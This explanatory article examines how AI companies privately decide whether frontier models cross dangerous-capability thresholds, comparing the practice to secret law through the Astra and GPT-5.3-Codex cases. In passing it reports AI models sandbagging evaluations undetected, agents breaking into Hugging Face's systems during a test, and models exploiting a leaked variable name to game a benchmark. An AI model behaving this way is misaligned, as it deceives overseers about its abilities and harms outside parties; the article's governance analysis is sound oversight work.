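# Secret company determinations about whether frontier AI models cross risk thresholds

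## Risk thresholds, company determinations and the idea of secret law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Examples include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company is to strengthen its safeguards.

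At present, the company that develops a model decides whether it has reached a threshold. This decision is called a determination. The company may find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot rule out that it has. Companies make determinations mostly in private. They publish some of the results, often in summary or with passages redacted, and outsiders may not hear about the rest.

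The practice is only a few years old. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to particular precautions at each, and stands ready to pause if the precautions are not in place. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more have joined them since. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had published policies by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting a model's development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their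 thresholds, and to comply with it.

### The wording of a threshold

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at Critical creates a way of causing such harm that has no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, told only the general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish. It also reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems"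 and build working attacks on them.

These descriptions give no number for how many systems count as "many" or how good a system's defenses must be before it counts as hardened. Whoever applies the threshold has to supply those numbers, or at least act as if they existed.

Anthropic defines one threshold, on automated AI research, in more detail. It will treat the threshold as met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automation. For the second condition, the pace must be double the fastest that the company has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate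 of progress then means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress. Readers can therefore work out what "double" means, but it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, which remains a matter of judgment.

### What turns on a determination

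When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. At the Critical threshold, it must also have the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

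The rules for Critical therefore cover internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. This matters for secrecy because outsiders can test a model that is on sale and may catch a mistake in the company's assessment, but they can't test one that only the company's staff and software can access.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows how a determination can affect a model's development, release and internal use. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had found that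 Astra did meet the Critical threshold and had delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not Critical, so the two models cover all three possible outcomes, in which the threshold is not met, cannot be ruled out, or is met. OpenAI released Astra two days after the September announcement, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Astra models now had to pass tests of whether they behave as intended before staff could use them. A period of restricted use followed before they became more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

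Such measures are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model runs it covers. OpenAI attributes its slowdown to both the determination and an incident shortly before it, in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI dates its two-week pause in some training to that incident.

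OpenAI kept developing Astra under tighter controls. Despite its instruction to halt, the framework allows continued development once the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. It was up to OpenAI to judge both the model's abilities and whether the August measures already amounted to such safeguards.

Whether a model crosses a threshold sometimes makes little difference to its safeguards. OpenAI released two more models in November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses each kind of capability separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Under the 2025 text of the framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only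 a security standard that the other two ratings already require. Astra's self-improvement rating therefore added no safeguard, though it gave outsiders some information about the pace of AI research.

The consequences also depend on the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer includes an unconditional promise to stop. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. If it now finds that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, its plans include keeping and analyzing logs of all critical AI development work and getting outside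 review of its Risk Reports, the periodic documents in which it argues how much risk its models pose.

### The five parts of a determination

A determination includes more than a yes-or-no answer, and a company can disclose one part of it while withholding another. A hypothetical case illustrates these parts.

A company named Larkfield has published a threshold much like OpenAI's. A model crosses the threshold if it can break into many hardened systems without human help. Larkfield tests a new model, Heron, on twelve hardened systems. Heron breaks into five unaided, and into two more after an engineer restarts it when it gets stuck. Larkfield's safety committee takes "many" to mean more than half of the systems tested, and it counts a restart as human help. Since five out of twelve is 42%, the committee concludes that Heron has not crossed the threshold, and Larkfield sets Heron to work on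 the company's own software without the stronger safeguards.

| Part of the determination | In Heron's case | What an outsider who sees it can do |
|---|---|---|
| That the company made one | The committee ruled on Heron on March 3 | Ask what it decided |
| The outcome | Not crossed | Check that Larkfield treats Heron accordingly |
| The interpretation of the threshold | "Many" means more than half; a restart is human help | Dispute the reading, and hold Larkfield to it next time |
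| The reasons | Five is less than half of twelve, and the committee thinks the tests drew out Heron's full ability | Check whether the conclusion follows |
| The evidence | Records of all twelve attempts, including the restarts | Count again, or show that the tests were too easy or too hard |

If the committee had ignored the restarts, Heron would have scored seven out of twelve, or 58%, and crossed the threshold. The outcome depends on how the committee interpreted "human help" in the threshold, and Larkfield's published framework does not include that interpretation. An outsider who had only the test records would see seven successful break-ins and a verdict of "not crossed", and could not tell whether the committee had miscounted or followed a policy. If Larkfield disclosed only the interpretation, outsiders would know exactly what to ask about, and hackers would learn nothing useful.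 If it never mentions that the committee met, nobody outside has a reason to ask.

A company can disclose some parts of a determination and withhold others, except that announcing the outcome also reveals that a determination was made. For Astra, OpenAI published the outcome, an outline of its reasons and a fair amount of evidence, including a perfect score on a public test of attack-building and a working chain of attacks on a hardened browser. It did not say how many systems count as "many". This omission did little harm because OpenAI had reached the more burdensome conclusion, that the threshold was crossed, and a stricter reading of "many" could only have spared it that burden. If a company found that a threshold was "not crossed", the same omission would leave outsiders unable to tell whether the model was far below the threshold or the company had raised it.

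OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", but it may redact or summarize them, for example to protect safety or intellectual property, so outsiders aren't guaranteed any particular part. Whether an internal deployment can count as a major deployment is also open to interpretation.

### Secret law

Governments faced a version of this problem earlier with secret law, which consists of rules, or authoritative interpretations of rules, that a government applies without publishing them. In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, Goitein (2016) counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. She counts it as secret if the public cannot see it, even when a few members of Congress can.

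The two best-known American examples of secret law come from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). OLC is the Justice Department office whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding. In 2004 *The Washington Post* revealed an OLC memorandum which concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. FISC rules on intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret. The public statute let the National Security Agency collect phone records only if they were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign intelligence. From 2006 the court secretly allowed the agency to collect the records of all customers of Verizon Business, a large telephone company, on the theory that relevant records were somewhere among them. In both cases, in Goitein's words, "the law on the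 books misled the public" about what the government was doing.

The comparison with AI companies is natural because the rule is public in both settings but its application is not. FISC had to decide what "relevant" covers, much as Larkfield's committee had to decide what "many" covers, and both did so in secret from anyone who might object. Goitein also distinguishes secret law from the secret implementation of a law, because law is more general and lasts longer. By that standard, the interpretation of a threshold is the part of a determination that most resembles secret law, since a company that has decided what "many" means can apply the answer to later models. The test records for a single model are more like the details of a single operation.

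Unlike secret law, these determinations come from private companies. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own frameworks, can rewrite them, and do not govern anyone through them. People have a claim to know the law they live under, but it is not obvious that they have the same claim to know a private firm's deliberations.

Complete openness is hardly practical in either setting. The evidence about Astra included ways to attack widely used kinds of software, and a surveillance ruling may describe an operation that is still running. Leaks, lawsuits and pressure from Congress have forced the US government to try partial disclosure. In 2015, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to make significant FISC opinions public, with redactions or in summary where necessary. Companies that publish only parts of a determination are attempting something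 similar, with less experience. How much can they withhold while still allowing outsiders to detect and contest a wrong determination?

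## How a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

What a company can withhold depends on who makes a determination, what evidence they use and what they write down. OpenAI describes its process step by step in its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 15, 2025 appears to be the current one. When OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its own approach. The cybersecurity threshold it applied to Astra in September 2026 still had the 2025 wording. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it seems not to have published an update before Astra reached that level. The 2025 text lists security practices for models at High but none for models at Critical.

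### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first has to decide whether the framework covers a model. It applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any internal-only agent that substantially advances the frontier. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides doubtful cases. If the group decides that the framework does not cover a model, OpenAI makes no determination about thresholds and does not have to tell anyone outside the company that the question came up.

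Every covered model then goes through automated tests. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so the tests measure related skills, such as finding mistakes in laboratory work. OpenAI sets an indicative score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have reached the capability threshold. To draw out the model's full ability, the testers use its most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds.

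OpenAI used four biology tests to assess Astra against the High threshold. It based the indicative scores on the performance of human experts, using roughly the 80th percentile of experts for three of the tests.

| Test | Indicative score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
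| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, because a model that has learned to refuse a question may well be able to answer it. On the test of hands-on knowledge, this rule moved Astra from well below the indicative score to above it, so Astra passed three of the four tests instead of two. The rule is cautious, and OpenAI published it. Like Larkfield's rule about restarts, it shows how an interpretation can change a result.

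OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. For example, in a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim models inferred that exactly one would, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true".

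After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", which means more evidence from sources such as expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group does not have to follow the test scores. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. OpenAI does not specify how many tests a model must pass, or how much weight the group should give to a test it suspects is too easy.

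The text is a little unclear about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group "determines" this and "recommends" what to do about it, while OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes "all final decisions". Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so it presumably has the final say on whether a threshold has been crossed. It appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The main check on leadership is the board of directors, which can reverse decisions and whose Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

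If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. It may consider what other companies' models can already do. The group then sends leadership another recommendation.

OpenAI records more of this decision process than it promises to publish. Its promises apply only to "major deployments" and cover some steps of the process more fully than others.

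| Step | Part of the determination | What OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the framework covers the model | That OpenAI made a determination | Nothing specific |
| Automated tests and deep dives | The evidence | The scope of testing and the evaluations in each category, redacted or summarized where necessary |
| Setting indicative scores and reading the words of the threshold | The interpretation | Nothing specific |
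| The Safety Advisory Group's finding | The outcome and the reasons | Nothing specific, though OpenAI keeps a record and employees may request a summary |
| Leadership's decision | The outcome and the reasons | The reasoning for the deployment decision, and the safeguards if the model is beyond High, redacted or summarized where necessary |
| The board's review | Any change to the outcome | Nothing specific |

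Strictly speaking, OpenAI promises to explain why it deployed a model, not why it rated the model's abilities as it did. Readers can usually infer the rating, because OpenAI describes the safeguards for a model beyond High. But the promise hardly applies when OpenAI decides not to deploy a model. It also does not cover how OpenAI interprets a threshold, which is the part most like law, unless OpenAI counts that interpretation as part of its reasoning.

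### What a low score can settle

If a model stays below the indicative scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and end its review. If the model exceeds them, the group still has to judge whether it has the capability, and may order more research first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document of May 2026, similarly says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

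There is a reasonable case for screening models with automated tests and reserving laboratory studies for those with worrying results. Doctors often use cheap and expensive tests in the same way. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often and could hardly run a laboratory study for every update. But screening is only safe if the first test seldom misses a real case. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold than the procedure implies.

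OpenAI used four biology tests, three of them new, in which Astra had to make predictions about proteins and viruses. Astra fell short of the indicative score on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. On one test, about the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative score of 0.600. On another, about how mutations affect a human protein, its best result was 0.40 against 0.60.

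The significance of these gaps depends on where OpenAI set the indicative scores. OpenAI wrote that setting the score was difficult for each of the three new tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case partly on a statistical baseline. It expects to revise both the methods and the scores. If it had chosen 0.5 instead of 0.6 for the virus-shell test, both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed. This doesn't make 0.6 the wrong choice, but an outsider who wants to check the verdict needs the indicative scores and the grounds for them as well as the model's results. In this case OpenAI published the scores and outlined how it had arrived at them, which is more than its framework requires.

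A model might also score low because it is holding back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests, but a low score from a model with this ability deserves less trust than the same score from a model without it. The 2025 framework's remedy for models that hold back is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true performance.

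If a company wrongly decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, the mistake is harder to find later than the opposite one. Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a Safeguards Report, a second review and a public description of the safeguards. Otherwise the process can end with the Capabilities Report, which leaves board members, employees and regulators with less to examine.

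### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic does not set indicative scores in advance. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests beforehand, on the grounds that they might miss new risks or prove too strict. Instead, it required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. A low score could support that case but could not settle it alone. The current policy, version 3.4 of July 8, 2026, keeps this flexibility but words the requirement more loosely. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and explain why.

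Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

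Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which includes deciding what a threshold means. OpenAI assigns that task to no one in particular, except on the question of which models its framework covers.

Some of Anthropic's interpretations are public because the company rewrote its threshold for automated AI research to include them. After readers found the word "double" ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) specified in April 2026 that it referred to the pace of AI progress. In July it settled a harder case, in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, but without AI tools progress would now have slowed to half that rate, or a threefold gain per year. If the tools double the slower rate, the year's gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold again. AI has doubled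 the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might just continue without accelerating.

This reading narrows the threshold, and it is debatable. A company whose research would run at half speed without its AI systems depends on them heavily, whatever the overall trend. But people outside Anthropic can debate the reading because the company dated the change and explained it in the policy's changelog. If the Responsible Scaling Officer had adopted the same reading in a memo, the verdicts would have been the same, but outsiders could not have known why.

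The evidence behind a determination can be weak even when the company publishes how it interprets the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models.

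Anthropic's disclosure promises go further than OpenAI's in that they cover some models the public may never get. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions, that must contain evidence, reasoning and conclusions. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or from the model's own misbehavior, than any model it has publicly analyzed. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, and outsiders cannot see when, or whether, it has considered the question.

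Google DeepMind builds in a margin of safety below its risk thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) defines "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations". They also set alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that a model that triggers an alert should not reach the critical level before the next assessment. Later versions of the model get a new full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

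When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, usually safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it could also let a company keep finding that its models are below the threshold. An outsider would need to see both the old and new thresholds to tell which had happened. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

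If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's framework requires deployment safeguards only for external release. If the critical level is for automated AI research, the framework also requires them for high-risk internal deployment. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company itself assesses whether a risk meets that description.

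### Four verdicts

Besides "crossed", "not crossed" and "cannot rule out", companies use a fourth verdict, "treated as". Under this verdict, a company acts as if the model had crossed the threshold, without saying whether it believes the model has.

OpenAI's 2025 procedure has no separate outcome for cases where the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed it, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI explains in its legal framework that in such cases it has treated models as crossing the threshold, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It did so with Astra in biology. After the three passes out of four, OpenAI wrote that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. But in the summary of the same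 document, it wrote that it had determined that Astra "reaches" the High level, so someone who read only the summary would think this was a finding rather than a precaution.

Anthropic's wording shifted in a similar way between two models. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns the ability to replace the rare experts a group would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 "as having" CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged outright that the later Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

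A company may report an uncertain "not crossed" or a "cannot rule out" on much the same evidence, depending on how it treats its doubt. OpenAI brought in stricter controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic's doubt about CB-2 did not change its verdict, although the company kept the previous model's biological safeguards in place for Claude Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards. A company interprets the threshold when it decides how sure it must be to announce "not crossed". None of the three companies has published a figure for this, so an outsider cannot tell whether two companies that report "not crossed" mean the same thing.

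### The Astra determination

Astra's cybersecurity rating went from "cannot rule out" to "crossed" in less than four weeks. OpenAI's tests in the first days of August 2026 pointed to large advances in programming and hacking. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It published the outcome and the text of the threshold, but disclosed only that internal evaluations and expert assessments had led to the conclusion. On August 18, OpenAI still referred to "preliminary evidence". It announced the final rating on September 1 and gave a much longer account in the system card two days later.

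These events fit the framework fairly well. The weeks after August 6 served as a deep dive, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards without waiting for the result, as the framework provides when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The deliberations stayed private. Neither the August 7 nor the September 1 announcement mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders do not know what it found about Astra's abilities or whether its members agreed.

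The evidence came from public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and experts. The most striking benchmark result was Astra's perfect score on a public test of building attacks, but OpenAI had reason to discount it. The test uses known flaws in a browser component, which the model could have learned about in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. On a public test of working out how software functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

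The tests with human experts matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. When the specialists realized that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections, they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

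The threshold requires success "without human intervention". Someone could argue that the second request was an intervention, just as Larkfield's committee counted a restart as human help, but OpenAI evidently did not see it that way. Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, raise a similar question about what counts as "hardened". Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

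OpenAI published this unfavorable evidence and still concluded that Astra was Critical. Its account of the cybersecurity tests compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and cites no indicative score for Critical, so OpenAI seems to have made a holistic judgment. It shows how it read the threshold mainly by paraphrasing it. OpenAI writes that meeting the threshold means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". "Well-protected" is easier to satisfy than "hardened", and the paraphrase allows a person to intervene as long as they don't guide each step. On this reading, the browser attack counts, and Irregular's failures against fully hardened targets don't rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI may not have meant the paraphrase as an interpretation, but critics can quote it if the company reads the threshold more strictly for a later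 model.

Most of what OpenAI withheld was evidence. It left out the names of the products that Astra broke into, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the flaws might not yet have been fixed. It published a summary of its Safeguards Report but withheld details that could help attackers. It also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, though it showed them to selected outside experts. These omissions don't hide the outcome or the main reasons for it, but outsiders can't check how well defended the browser and the operating system were, and so can't test OpenAI's use of the word "hardened".

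## Disputed and undisclosed determinations

OpenAI published enough about Astra for outsiders to dispute how it interpreted the threshold, but outsiders often have less information. Between 2025 and late 2026, companies relied on interpretations that their frameworks did not state, changed their rules shortly before those rules became relevant, and did not disclose how they rated unreleased models.

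### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model had passed all three screening tests, which covered professional hacking competitions, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

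For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires several protections, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the charge and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

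The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column on the risks of a High model, not in the column that lists the safeguards. According to the risk column, such a model could help attackers automate their work and do more of it, and one that also had long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's own controls, such as the isolated environments in which it runs models. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but does not mention autonomy.

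OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The misalignment safeguards address the danger that a model will escape the company's controls, which the framework describes as arising only when the model is autonomous. Another table lists a possible response to long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category. This requirement would be partly redundant if every model at High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards anyway.

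The critics seem to be right about the wording, although OpenAI's reading is not absurd. A drafter who wants to limit a requirement normally puts the limit next to it, and OpenAI did so elsewhere in the same list, where it requires safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

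OpenAI's reading also depended on its judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It treated the model as lacking this ability because its tests had not shown it, even though it treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability.

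The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This objection is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as enough independent action to bring about a severe threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. A model could finish long programming tasks and still not meet that definition. But the benchmarks do show that the model's autonomy was uncertain, and that uncertainty was enough to trigger OpenAI's other cybersecurity safeguards.

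This dispute was possible because OpenAI had published both the rating and its reading of the rule. If it had left the reading out of the system card, outsiders would have seen a High rating without the misalignment safeguards, but could not have told whether OpenAI had overlooked the requirement or decided it did not apply. But OpenAI published the reading only when it released the model, so nobody outside could object before the reading took effect. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. The 2025 text of the framework still lists the requirement without the condition, so someone who reads only the framework would not learn how OpenAI applies it.

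The argument also mattered legally, because California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The promise to halt development

OpenAI's best-known promise is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical risk threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra first let outsiders see how OpenAI applies this promise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, to allow time to work out further protections. OpenAI's own announcements describe a more piecemeal approach. Most of the paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

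| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | A more limited and secure way of executing code, "fairly quickly"; later, smaller-scale training |
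| August 7, when it could not rule out Critical | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | Work with Astra that met them |
| August 18 | A "significant number" of Astra workloads, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Some training and evaluation of Astra |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| September 1, when it rated Astra Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release, which followed two days later |

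OpenAI never announced a complete stop to work on Astra. Whether it kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect and what satisfied it. If only a finding of "crossed" counts, the promise took effect around September 1, four days after OpenAI restarted its large training run. OpenAI's practice of treating "cannot rule out" models as over the threshold suggests that this finding also counts. On that reading, the promise took effect on the night of August 6, and OpenAI announced stricter controls the next day. The promise required OpenAI only to specify adequate safeguards, not to finish installing them, so on this reading the required halt could have lasted less than a day. The separate rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development would still have applied.

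OpenAI could reasonably reply that the clause is meant to prevent unprotected work, and that it stopped that work. A total halt would also have stopped safety research, which OpenAI moved into the new, more secure environments first. But outsiders cannot check whether the controls were good enough, because OpenAI had not published the standard it judged them by. It listed many controls, including isolated testing environments and encryption of the model, but the framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with, and the August 7 announcement does not present the new controls as that standard.

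The two-week pause is also weak evidence that the clause worked. OpenAI says the pause came right after the break-in, which did not involve Astra. If the break-in caused the pause, the determination about Astra led only to the narrower restrictions of August 7. Fortune reported that OpenAI put the emphasis somewhat differently to journalists, saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Neither account describes what most people would expect "halt further development" to mean.

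Still, OpenAI did impose restrictions, and Fortune called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

### Rules that change near a threshold

A company can avoid an inconvenient interpretation of its rules by changing them. On August 18, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one, with monitoring and evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The 2025 framework barely addresses models that are dangerous while still in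 training, so OpenAI had good reasons to revise it, and the changes it described would make the framework stricter.

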